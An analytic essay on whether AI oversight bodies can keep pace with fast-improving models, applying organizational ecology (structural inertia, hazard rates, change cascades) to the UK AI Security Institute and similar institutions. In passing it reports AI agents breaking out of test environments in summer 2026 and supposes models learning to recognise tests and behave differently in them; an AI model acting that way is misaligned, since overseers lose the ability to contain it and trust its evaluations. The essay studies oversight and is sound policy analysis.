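# Can AI safety institutions adapt as fast as the technology they oversee?

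## What would it mean for an AI safety institution to keep up?

An AI safety institution is a body whose task is to test, regulate, set standards for or restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some are part of governments, and others are part of standards organizations or the companies that build the models. Many were created in 2023 or later. The models they oversee change within months, and it is an open question whether organizations with staff, budgets, legal mandates and habits can change nearly as fast.

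Organizational ecology is the study of how populations of organizations change as their members begin, transform and end. Researchers collect the life histories of whole populations, such as every newspaper in a city, and look for statistical patterns. Applying their findings to AI oversight first requires defining "keeping up", which could mean several things.

### Four kinds of body and what each must update

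A government testing institute examines AI models and tells the government what the models can do. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. A regulator can also compel companies to act, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications that companies adopt by choice or because a law or a customer requires them.

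The fourth kind is the company safety team, which works inside an AI developer, tests its models and argues for or against releasing them, often under a written policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments requested at a 2023 summit, counts twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary.

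Each of these bodies has to update its knowledge (what current models can do and what harm they have done), its methods (the tests it uses to find this out), its rules (what it requires of others or of itself) and its powers (what it may do when someone breaks a rule or when no rule covers a danger). These change at very different speeds, partly because different people control them. An institute with access to a new model can learn something important in a week, but its engineers may need months to build a better test. A new rule usually needs consultation and a vote, and new powers need approval from a legislature or, inside a company, from its leaders.

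A body can therefore learn quickly and still be unable to act. In July 2025 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), the minister who replied in *AI Security Institute*, pointed instead to existing regulators, which the government thought best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In April 2026 another minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's role as building an evidence base and informing government decisions. The division of labor was the same in September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that ministers would consider strengthening the country's cybersecurity framework and that AISI would supply evidence and expertise. On these accounts, if AISI found a model dangerous,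 it would have to persuade a minister, a regulator or the developer to act.

AISI's methods, by contrast, have changed fast. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, for the first time. Its staff then built harder simulations. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models solved the hardest of these in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off for the test. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. A public body probably could not renew its tests much faster than that, yet the newest test is already too easy to distinguish the two strongest models.

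Company safety teams see new models earliest. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than any available to the public, and that developers keep much of what they know about their models private. But a company's safety team has only the powers that management gives it, and management can withdraw them.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

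Scholars worried about slow oversight well before the current generation of AI. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) called it the pacing problem. They described a widening gap, with science and technology accelerating while legal and ethical oversight slowed. If they were right that oversight had slowed, overseers caused some of the gap, and that part could close without anyone slowing the technology.

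Even prompt oversight might fail, for a reason David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the two conditions he thought necessary for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology does or will cause harm, and they must be able to change it in a way that prevents the harm. Early in a technology's life, they lack the knowledge. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people know about the harm, changing the technology has become expensive and slow.

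Collingridge's example was the automobile. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. By the time he wrote, anyone could see the harms, but changing course was hard because so many other technologies had grown up around the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that politics also makes change hard, because groups with a stake in keeping the technology have formed around it and obstruct control.

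Even a slow technology can produce the Collingridge dilemma, although the Technology Liberation Front essay treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The automobile spread over decades, and Collingridge still thought control had come too late. Speed shortens the time between when it is too early to know a technology's effects and when it is too late to change the technology.

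Collingridge proposed giving up on prediction and favoring decisions he called corrigible, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy pointed out that corrigibility costs money, for monitoring and for keeping alternatives open, and that how much to spend depends on how often and how badly things will go wrong, which Collingridge had said nobody could predict. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Under complete ignorance, Croy argued, there is no reason to prefer a correctable path to any other. But he thought ignorance is seldom complete. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the automobile.

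That seems right, and it is a good part of the case for testing institutes. Measuring what a model can do today gives a partial forecast of what people will do with such models next year, which is enough to start deciding how much flexibility is worthwhile.

Bengio and colleagues call a similar bind in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective rule, and one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime. They note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. During those years, developers can find new ways to increase capability that the drafters did not anticipate, which is a problem for legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training. These time scales do not show how much becomes outdated in one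 policy cycle.

### A measure of pace

In the September statement, Narayan told Parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models (the most advanced ones) could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models substantially exceeded that trend.

The figure comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. AISI gave models self-contained hacking problems, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, and assigned each problem the time a human expert would need. It had timed experts on somewhat more than a third of the problems and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. From each model's successes and failures, it calculated the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. A curve through the best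 models at each date showed this length doubling every 4.7 months, which is presumably the minister's five.

If task length doubles every $D$ months and an institution revises a rule every $R$ months, task length grows between revisions by a factor of

$$2^{R/D}$$

With $D = 5$, the length of tasks that models can handle would double 7.2 times in a 36-month revision cycle, growing about 147-fold. In a six-month cycle, it would double 1.2 times, growing about 2.3-fold. Starting from 16 minutes, models would be able to handle 37-minute tasks when the six-month rule next came up for revision, and 39-hour tasks, roughly a working week, when the 36-month rule did.

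Proposed cycles vary even more widely. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that public institutions review their AI governance every quarter or half-year, but bases this on a synthesis of other work and did not test it. At the other extreme, critics of a bill objected in written evidence on the UK Parliament's website that a minister would have to report only at intervals of up to five years. The table shows how much task length would grow over each of these intervals at three doubling times. AISI itself estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, and it calculates 4.2 months from software tests by METR, a research nonprofit.

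| Time between revisions | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 36 months | 23-fold | 147-fold | 380-fold |
| 60 months | 181-fold | 4,096-fold | about 20,000-fold |

Which doubling time is correct matters a great deal when rules are revised on a long cycle, but hardly at all on a short one. A legislature that revises a rule every three years is therefore implicitly relying on a forecast. Drafting time adds to the lag. If officials need a year to turn evidence into a rule, then even on a six-month cycle the evidence is 18 months old just before the next revision, and task length has grown about twelvefold since it was gathered.

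None of this measures AI as a whole. AISI's researchers warn that their curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and their set of problems is narrow. Only six of the problems would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12, so the 39-hour task in the example is far longer than any in the set. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already solve nearly all of those six under a deliberately tight limit on how much text they may process.

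The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though no model had improved in between, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Over 36 months, the old doubling time implies roughly a 1,100-fold increase and the new one roughly a 5,100-fold increase.

Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models' hacking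 ability is rising steeply and is fairly well measured, but a regulator worried about bad judgment in welfare decisions faces a different trend, which nobody has measured as well.

A rule becomes outdated when models pass a capability threshold that its drafters relied on, and these thresholds differ greatly between rules. A fixed list of required tests may be worthless within a year, while a duty to report serious incidents within days means much the same whether a model can work alone for an hour or a week. An overseer therefore doesn't have to become 147 times better in three years because task length grew 147-fold.

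The incidents of summer 2026 offer some evidence both ways. Narayan told Parliament that existing best-practice security measures, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. If so, existing knowledge was good enough for the new models, but it wasn't properly applied. (AISI had suffered one of the incidents itself, so the government had some reason to favor that interpretation.) But Narayan also said that every affected organization had met the cybersecurity standards of its jurisdiction, so complying with the rules as written had not protected them.

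It makes more sense to define keeping up by delay than by growth. An institution keeps up if it notices a relevant change, works out a response and gets someone with authority to act before the change does serious harm. Fast learning helps only up to a point, since saving a week in testing makes little difference if the response then has to wait two years for a law.

### Reform, replacement and the hazard rate

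Changing the institution or replacing it with a new one can shorten that delay. Organizational ecologists expect changing an existing institution to be difficult because of structural inertia, the tendency of an organization to reorganize more slowly than its environment changes. They distinguish an organization's core features (its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and the public it serves) from details that are easier to alter.

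Reform changes an organization's core features while the same organization continues. Replacement closes the organization and transfers its function to another. Termination without successor closes the organization, and its function lapses. Renaming changes an organization's name but not its core features.

Official announcements are a poor guide to which of these has happened, so it helps to check whether the legal basis, staff, mandate and power carried over. The legal basis and staff show whether the organization itself continues. If it does, the event is a reform when its mandate or power has changed substantially, and a renaming otherwise. If the organization does not continue, the event is a replacement when another body has taken up the mandate with enough power to carry it out, and a termination without successor otherwise.

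AISI's change of name is a mild test case. Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. If that is right, only the name changed, since the institute already had that focus. A skeptic could answer that replacing "safety" with "security" narrowed the institute's stated goals, and that because stated goals are a core feature of an institution, this was a small reform. Comparing the institute's work before and after the change would be better evidence than the minister's letter.

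In other cases, the test's four questions get different answers. A government may keep a body's statute and name but remove most of its staff, or it may give a mandate to a successor but withhold the power to demand information from companies. Recording the first case simply as survival, or the second simply as replacement, would hide what had happened to oversight, so it is better to report the four answers separately.

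Researchers compare how often organizations end by using the hazard rate, the chance that an organization still operating at a given time ends in the next period. Suppose a government founds 100 agencies in one year. If ten close in the first year, the hazard rate is 10 percent. If nine of the remaining 90 close in the second year, the rate is still 10 percent, even though fewer agencies closed. If 16 of the remaining 81 close in the third year, the rate roughly doubles, to about 20 percent. Because the rate is always a share of the survivors, researchers can see whether old organizations run a higher or lower risk than young ones, which a count of closures would obscure.

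The hazard can also be calculated separately for each kind of ending, though a reform does not count as one. If seven of the first ten agencies to close passed their functions to another body and three did not, the first-year hazard of replacement was 7 percent and that of termination without a successor was 3 percent.

These rates are unstable for AI testing institutes because there are few institutes and all of them are young. In a population of ten, one closure in a year gives a hazard rate of 10 percent, and a second raises it to 20 percent. Most of the statistical evidence on how organizations age and end therefore has to come from older and much larger populations.

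## Why do organizations resist changing their core features?

Hannan dates organizational ecology to *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, a 1977 article he wrote with John Freeman. Most researchers then assumed that managers keep organizations suited to their surroundings by watching for threats and opportunities and changing the structure in response. Hannan and Freeman doubted that managers could usually change it enough, and they listed the obstacles. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that the qualities that lead people to trust an organization also make it resist change. If they were right, an AI regulator that people trust will tend to adapt slowly.

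### Obstacles to change

Some of the obstacles on the 1977 list are internal. An organization has spent money on equipment and specialists that it can't easily use for another purpose, and its leaders don't fully know what their own staff are doing. Reorganizing also upsets a political balance, because one department's gain is usually another's loss. The losers object at once, while the benefits go to the organization as a whole and may take years to arrive, so leaders often drop the plan. Once people have agreed on procedures and on who does what, opponents of a change can also appeal to that precedent, and some options are never considered. Hannan and Freeman noted that few research universities seriously consider giving up teaching when enrollment falls.

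Organizations also face external obstacles to change. Legal and tax barriers make it hard to enter or leave a field, and governments sometimes prevent a firm from abandoning an activity. Information about an organization's surroundings is hardest to get when conditions are unstable, which is when leaders most need it. An organization that has earned public acceptance for doing one thing may lose it by doing another. And a strategy that would work for one organization alone may fail if many others adopt it.

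Nearly all of this applies to AI overseers. An institute that has hired cybersecurity specialists can't turn them into experts on labor markets. A statute may stop a regulator from dropping a duty that has become pointless. Developers' secrecy makes outside information hard to get. If every national testing institute moved into cyber testing because models are advancing fast there, each choice would be defensible, but other risks would go unwatched.

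### Reliability, accountability and selection

These obstacles explain why an organization finds change difficult, but not why inert organizations are so common instead of being driven out by flexible rivals. Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that selection tends to favor inert organizations.

Hannan and Freeman argued that clients, investors and members often value reliability and accountability above efficiency. A group of talented people brought together for a single job can sometimes do it better or more cheaply than an organization can. An organization's advantage is that it does the job to about the same standard every time (reliability) and can show how it used its resources and reached its decisions (accountability).

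Both qualities require a structure that reproduces itself, keeping much the same roles, rules and lines of authority from day to day. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, trace this reproducibility to learning and coordination among staff and to acceptance by and regular dealings with outsiders, all of which take time to develop. But whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change. For example, new employees can learn an outdated procedure from their colleagues as easily as a current one.

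The last step in the argument is selection. People withdraw support from organizations that are unreliable or can't account for their actions, so those organizations don't last as long. The survivors are disproportionately organizations that keep reproducing the same structure, and these are also the ones that resist change. Their resistance to change is a side effect of what people reward, which is reliability and accountability. Hannan and Freeman had treated inertia in 1977 as a reason to study selection, but here they explain it as a result of selection.

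The selection step of the argument is doubtful for public bodies. A newspaper that loses its readers closes, but politicians decide whether an agency survives, and they may keep an unreliable one for decades. The earlier steps don't depend on any organization closing. A public body that people expect to be reliable and accountable needs a reproducible structure, which makes change hard even if nothing threatens the body's existence.

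Hannan and Freeman define an organization's inertia relative to how fast its surroundings change. Suppose a regulator needs two years to reorganize. If it oversees elevators, and elevator technology changes noticeably every twenty years, the regulator is not inert. But if the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubles every five months, it grows about 28-fold in two years. The same regulator, with the same staff, rules and habits, would be inert if it oversaw AI. An AI overseer could therefore adapt faster than any other body in its government and still be inert in this sense.

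### Why a regulator is slow

A regulator has stronger reasons than most organizations to be reliable and accountable. When it fines a company or blocks a product, the company can usually challenge the decision in court. The judge may ask whether the regulator followed its own published procedure, what evidence it had and whether it treated similar companies alike. To answer, the regulator needs written rules, complete records and staff who apply the rules consistently. Companies also need to predict its decisions, since they may commit money years ahead.

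If a regulator adopts a better test in March, a company that failed the old test in February has grounds to complain. The regulator's lawyers will therefore want to keep the old test until they can justify the new one in writing.

An institute that only tests and advises avoids most of this, which may partly explain why AISI could replace its cyber tests within months. But a new task set can shift the measured trend by itself, as METR's did, so a minister who wants to compare this year's models with last year's has good reason to ask the testers to keep the same tests.

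If AISI had statutory powers, companies could challenge its decisions, and it would need the procedures and records that slow regulators down. The total delay might still fall if AISI no longer had to wait for others to act.

### Core and peripheral features

Even an inert organization can change some things easily. Hannan and Freeman pointed out in 1984 that universities change their textbooks constantly but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. The curriculum reflects the university's identity, and departments' shares of the budget depend on it.

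They ranked the four core features roughly from hardest to easiest to change: publicly stated goals, authority, technology, and the public an organization serves. They considered organization charts easier to change than any of these, because redrawing one doesn't raise "fundamental questions about the nature of the organization".

By this reasoning, a testing institute's individual tests resemble textbooks. Its core technology is giving a model tasks and judging the model by what it does. If models learned to recognize tests and behave differently in them, the institute might need quite different methods, along with new specialists, equipment and agreements with developers. How quickly it had replaced individual tests in the past would be a poor guide to how quickly it could make those changes.

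Hannan later abandoned the list. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll call it ad hoc and note that researchers testing the theory had counted a very wide variety of features as core. They propose that a change is significant if it puts other parts of the organization in breach of the organization's own rules and so forces them to change as well. By this standard, redrawing an organization chart can be a major change, though the 1984 theory treated it as relatively minor.

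The original list is still a convenient starting point, but the later test is more informative. By that test, AISI's name change mattered only if it forced teams to drop projects, hire different specialists or renegotiate what they could test.

### How one change sets off others

In Hannan and colleagues' model, an organization consists of units, some of which set rules for others. When one unit changes its structure, existing arrangements in a unit below it may break the new rules. The staff there take the first change as given, look nearby for a fix, and adopt the first one that works. Their fix may cause a third unit to break the rules. Sometimes the problem is a forgotten rule that applies again because of a change elsewhere.

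General Motors went through such a cascade after 1920, when it adopted a structure between pure centralization and pure decentralization. Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, recalled that nobody could have deduced from the plan which decisions would remain with the divisions. Managers had to work that out afterward, through further changes to product policy, coordination and finance.

To estimate the length of a cascade, Hannan and colleagues assume that a change in one unit forces a change in each unit directly below it with the same probability, $p$. The expected number of forced changes, listed for each unit that might start the cascade, is then

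$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^k R^k \mathbf{1}$$

Here $R$ is a matrix with a 1 wherever the row's unit sets rules for the column's unit and a 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The power $R^k$ counts the $k$-step routes from one unit to another, and $p^k$ is the chance that a change travels the whole of such a route. A unit's centrality is its score in $c$, and the organization's intricacy is the average centrality of its units.

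The model also includes viscosity, the typical time a unit takes to adjust. Intricacy multiplied by viscosity gives the expected total time that units spend reorganizing after a change that starts in a randomly chosen unit.

Suppose that $p$ is 0.5 and that each adjustment takes six weeks. For three ways of arranging three units, the formula gives these results:

| Design | Forced changes if the top unit starts | Average over all units (intricacy) | Expected time reorganizing |
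|---|---|---|---|
| Top unit sets rules for both others | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2 weeks |
| Top unit sets rules for the second, and the second for the third | 0.75 | 0.42 | 2.5 weeks |
| Top unit sets rules for both others, and the second also for the third | 1.25 | 0.58 | 3.5 weeks |

One extra link between the second and third units raises the expected time by three quarters compared with the first design. (Hannan and colleagues write that the top unit of the chain is more central than the top unit of the flat design. Their formula gives the opposite result whenever $p$ is below one, although the chain does have the higher average.)

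Real organizations have many more units. A cruder model, offered here only as an illustration and not taken from their article, gives a feel for what can happen in them. If each change triggers $m$ further changes on average, and $m$ is less than one, the expected total including the first change is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

The total is 2 changes when $m$ is 0.5 and 10 when $m$ is 0.9. Raising $m$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a change, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. Two regulators that look almost equally interconnected could therefore face very different amounts of work from the same reform. At $m = 1$ the sum is infinite, but a real cascade would end because an organization has a limited number of units and its leaders would eventually lose patience.

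A regulator that applies its strictest rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might want to apply them to models with certain capabilities instead. Its technical staff would need tests for those capabilities, which require specialists and secure computers that the budget doesn't cover. Companies would need guidance on when to run the tests. Lawyers would have to decide what result counts as proof, and inspectors would have to ask for documents that the old guidance didn't require companies to keep. A one-line amendment could easily require a year's work, mostly in departments it doesn't mention.

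Hannan and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that any unit is equally likely to start a cascade of changes. This probably underestimates the length of cascades at regulators, because their reforms often start at the top, with a new law or a new director, and changes that start in more central units set off longer cascades.

Reorganizing is dangerous in the model because units miss more opportunities while they are doing it, which leaves the organization with fewer resources and makes it less likely to survive. When Hewlett-Packard was preparing to spin off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying", a reference to early pilots who sometimes crashed because they were so absorbed in fixing a problem in the cockpit that they forgot to fly the plane.

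Aviation is a better comparison for a regulator than a business is. A distracted regulator may overlook a dangerous model or leave an incident report unread, and the harm falls first on other people, whereas a distracted business loses its own sales. Whether the regulator suffers too depends on whether anyone notices and how politicians react. The model's link between reorganizing and closing down is therefore weaker for public bodies, but reorganizing may do just as much harm.

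### Why survivors tend to be inert

If cascades raise an organization's risk of ending, organizations that start few of them should outlast the rest. *The Evolution of Inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) turns this idea into a theorem that median inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations, meaning one that no new organizations enter.

The share of inert organizations in a population can rise without any organization becoming more inert. Suppose a population starts with 50 flexible and 50 inert organizations, and none of them becomes more or less flexible. Each year, 20 percent of the remaining flexible organizations and 10 percent of the remaining inert ones disappear. After five years, about 16 flexible and 30 inert organizations are left, so the inert share has risen from half to nearly two thirds.

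According to Hannan and colleagues, resisting change gives organizations a greater survival advantage when their designs are intricate or opaque. In an opaque design, the people who start a change can't see how the organization's units depend on one another, so they underestimate what the change will cost and begin reorganizations they would have avoided with better foresight.

In 1999, when business was good, Xerox merged 36 billing centers into three while also moving its 15,000 sales staff from teams based on geography to teams based on industry. Billing errors multiplied, and salespeople spent much of their time sorting out problems instead of meeting their new customers. Sales fell, and within 18 months the new chief executive had lost the job. Xerox might have managed either reorganization alone, but its salespeople had to deal with the consequences of both.

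A third factor, a culture that rules out many possible structures, instead weakens selection for inertia. This may be because leaders can anticipate cultural opposition more easily than they can detect hidden connections between departments, and so attempt fewer ruinous changes.

The theorem follows from assumptions, above all that reorganizing uses up resources, and only studies of real populations can show how often those assumptions hold. It also doesn't apply directly to AI overseers, because their population is far from closed. Governments and companies have founded many such bodies since 2023, and flexible newcomers can keep the median level of inertia down even while flexible older bodies disappear. If no new bodies were founded, and if selection works on public bodies at all, the ones still operating after a decade or two would mostly be those that had changed least.

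### Can managers adapt their organizations anyway?

Many scholars think that organizational ecologists underrate managers. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) lists six debates, one of which is whether organizational forms change through internal adaptation or environmental selection. Another is whether outside constraints or managers' strategic choices determine what happens to organizations. These two questions are distinct, though easy to confuse. Managers could be entirely free to choose and still choose badly, in which case selection would mostly determine which organizations survive.

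The teaching note *Organizational Ecology* names two theories of how organizations can adapt. In performance feedback theory, which dates to work by Richard Cyert and James March in 1963, managers look for changes when results fall short of their targets. David Teece and colleagues argued in 1997 that some firms have "dynamic capabilities", roughly the ability to rebuild their skills and resources as markets shift. Under either theory, the leaders of an AI safety institution could reform it routinely. They might measure how long it took to respond to each new danger, treat a long delay as a failure and reorganize until the delays got shorter.

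Hannan and Freeman accepted that leaders make plans and that organizations sometimes adapt, but they doubted that adaptation accounts for most of the variety among organizations. In 1984 they added that restructuring helps only if it keeps pace with changes in the organization's surroundings. An overseer that spends two years reorganizing around today's models ends up with a structure suited to models that are two years old.

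Organizational ecologists also distrust much of the evidence for adaptation because it comes from studies of firms that prospered after reorganizing, which omit those that reorganized and failed. Hannan and colleagues see newer research as an advance because it follows complete populations, including the failures.

General Motors is an awkward case for the ecologists, since it reorganized on a huge scale and went on to dominate its industry. They reply that its main competitors were probably also suffering from reorganizations as the market expanded. Sloan partly credited mistakes by competitors, including Ford. The reply is plausible but rather convenient. If ecologists can attribute every success to rivals' troubles and count every failure as confirmation, no single case can count against them, so only comparisons across many organizations can settle the matter.

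The two sides have since moved closer together. By 1990, Singh and Lumsden were using the term "classical form" of ecology for the view that populations change largely through organizations being founded and closing. A later *Special Issue Introduction* on evolutionary approaches to strategy treats both learning and selection as processes that act on the variety among organizations.

The answer also depends on whose adaptation we mean. Hannan and Freeman acknowledged in 1977 that selection at one level can amount to adaptation at a higher one. A government that closes a slow testing institute and founds a better one has adapted, even though neither institute has. That may be good enough for the public, provided the new institute soon has the staff, test data and access to developers' models that the old one took years to acquire.

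## How do age and attempted change affect an organization's chances?

Replacing or reforming a slow institute makes sense only if the new or reformed institute is likely to survive. Organizational ecologists have studied whether organizations are more likely to close when they are young, when they are old or when they have just changed. Their findings conflict, partly because organizations differ and partly because the statistics are easy to misread. Most of the findings also concern survival rather than performance, and a testing institute could survive for decades with tests that no longer work.

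### How age could help or hurt

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations fail more often than established ones, a pattern now known as the liability of newness. In Singh and Lumsden's summary of his reasons, people in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles and how to work with one another, and they have to win over clients who already know and use an older organization. Hannan and Freeman predicted the same pattern from their theory of structural inertia, because an organization's structure becomes easier to reproduce with age and people support organizations that perform reliably. A new AI testing institute has to settle who signs off on a result and persuade developers to trust it with an unreleased model.

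Other researchers expect the danger to come a little later, a pattern they call the liability of adolescence. *Firm strategy and age dependence* (Henderson, 1999) summarizes their reasoning. Organizations usually start with a stock of assets they can live on for a while, so the risk of failure is low at first, rises as the stock runs down, and then falls among those that have found steadier support. A public body's initial stock includes political goodwill. A minister who has just announced an institute is unlikely to close it the following year, so surviving the first two years is weak evidence of lasting support.

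Two other theories predict that the risk of failure rises with age. The teaching note *Organizational Ecology* attributes the liability of senescence to growing bureaucracy and the liability of obsolescence to internal processes that no longer suit the environment. An elevator regulator that added forms and committees for thirty years while elevators barely changed would be senescent but not obsolete. Cutting procedures would help that regulator, but would do little for an AI regulator whose simple, quick procedures applied to the wrong kind of model.

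| Liability | How the risk of ending changes with age | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | Falls | Staff are still learning their roles, and outsiders don't yet trust the organization |
| Adolescence | Rises, then falls | The resources and goodwill from founding run out |
| Senescence | Rises | Rules and bureaucracy accumulate |
| Obsolescence | Rises | The environment moves away from what the organization does |

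Several aging processes can affect an organization at once. *Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, tested several together and found strong support for both maturation (roughly, improving with experience) and senescence (declining with age). The study also distinguished a commune's age from the age of its template, the general design its founders followed. Communes benefited when their template had become legitimate. The study found weaker evidence that old templates became obsolete, or that a changing environment made this worse.

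If a government replaces an old regulator with a new one built on the same template, the new regulator has the inexperience of a young organization and possibly the obsolescence of an old one. Communes differ greatly from government agencies, and the study's evidence that templates become obsolete was weaker than its other findings. Still, anyone proposing a new AI oversight body could usefully ask how old its design is.

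Stinchcombe also argued that organizations keep traces of the period in which they began, an effect later researchers called imprinting. Founders hire specialists, buy equipment and write rules that suit the conditions at the time, and these choices persist. On a strict version of this view, an institute that began by testing chatbots would keep testing chatbots after companies had moved on to autonomous agents. AISI's rapid move to harder simulated cyberattacks is evidence against the strict version, at least for individual tests.

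### Why the statistics disagree

By 1990, Singh and Lumsden thought that most of the evidence supported a "liability of newness", meaning that young organizations are more likely to fail than old ones. But they also noted that a population's failure rate could fall over time even if no organization became any safer, because those that were weak from the start would fail early and the strong ones would remain.

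Suppose that a government founds 100 agencies, of which 50 are frail and have a 30 percent chance of closing each year, and 50 are sturdy and have a 5 percent chance. None of them ever changes. In the first year the population's hazard rate is 17.5 percent. By the fifth year it is about 10.7 percent, and by the tenth about 6.5 percent, because most of the frail agencies have gone. An official who read those figures as proof that agencies grow out of their early troubles would be wrong about every agency in the group. (Singh and Lumsden note that Hannan still found a falling risk after allowing for unobserved differences of this kind, so sorting probably doesn't explain everything.)

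Size complicates the comparison further, because old organizations tend to be large and large ones tend to survive. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan separated the effects of age and size in a 1994 study of New York City's credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, from 1914 to 1990. They found that the risk of failure fell with size but rose with age. This fits a wider pattern that Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos draw from reviews of the field in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*. Among old organizations, risk tends to fall with age when researchers ignore size, and to rise once they account for changes in size.

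Growth could therefore hide the effects of aging on an AI safety institution for some time. An institute whose budget doubles every few years may become less likely to fail even as its methods go out of date. If the budget then stops growing, the institute continues to age without growth to offset the effects.

The choice of statistical model can reverse the apparent effect of age on an organization's risk of failure. Le Mens and colleagues recount that Daniel Levinthal analyzed one population of organizations in two ways. Under a standard hazard model, risk appeared to fall with age, a pattern called the liability of newness. Levinthal then modeled each organization's resources as a random walk, moving up or down by a partly random amount each period, with failure at zero. This model separates what happens to an individual organization from the effect of unlucky ones failing early, and under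 it risk appeared to rise with age.

### When the environment keeps moving

Le Mens and colleagues try to explain when each pattern should appear. Their theory concerns organizations that depend on an audience for resources. The audience can include customers, staff, government agencies and political constituents, so the theory can at least be stated for a public body.

An organization's appeal depends on how well its offer fits what the audience wants and on how skillfully the organization engages with that audience. Engagement improves with experience. But it only determines what share of the offer's potential appeal the organization achieves, and no amount of skill can rescue something that nobody wants. If $I$ is the potential appeal, $g$ the share achieved (between 0 and 1) and $C$ the combined appeal of competitors, the organization's fitness is

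$$\frac{I g}{I g + C}$$

Above a threshold set by its costs, the organization accumulates resources and its risk of failure falls. Below the threshold, it loses resources and the risk rises.

Suppose that $C$ is 20. A young organization with a potential appeal of 10 that achieves half of it has a fitness of 5/25, or 20 percent. Years later it achieves 90 percent, but the audience's wants have changed and its potential appeal is only 4. Its fitness has fallen to 3.6/23.6, or about 15 percent, even though it has become much better at its work and its competitors are no stronger.

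Le Mens and colleagues assume that organizations can adapt when young but that this capacity shrinks toward zero with age. A companion paper, *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, describes inertia as a tightening limit on the speed of change and proposes cultural resistance as one possible cause. Obsolescence sets in at the age when an organization's maximum speed of change falls permanently below the speed at which its audience's wants drift. The risk of failure may not rise immediately, because improving engagement can compensate for a while.

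The theory doesn't specify how quickly the capacity to adapt declines. If it halves every $H$ years from an initial speed $v$, and the audience's wants drift at a slower speed $d$, the age at which obsolescence sets in is

$$H \log_2 \frac{v}{d}$$

With a halving time of five years and an initial speed of 8 (in any units), an organization becomes obsolete after 15 years at a drift speed of 1, after 10 years at 2, and after 5 years at 4. At a drift speed of 8, it falls behind from the day it opens. Each doubling of the drift speed brings obsolescence five years sooner.

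The full theory allows three age patterns. An organization that starts above the threshold becomes safer for a time, then riskier. One that starts below the threshold but rises above it before obsolescence sets in is risky when young, safer in middle age and risky again when old. If obsolescence sets in before the organization crosses the threshold, it may never have a safer period. Le Mens and colleagues expect this last pattern in turbulent fields with high fixed costs and heavy investment in specialized knowledge, such as video games, semiconductors and hospitals. They expect obsolescence to be less likely among churches, local bank branches and bakeries in European cities.

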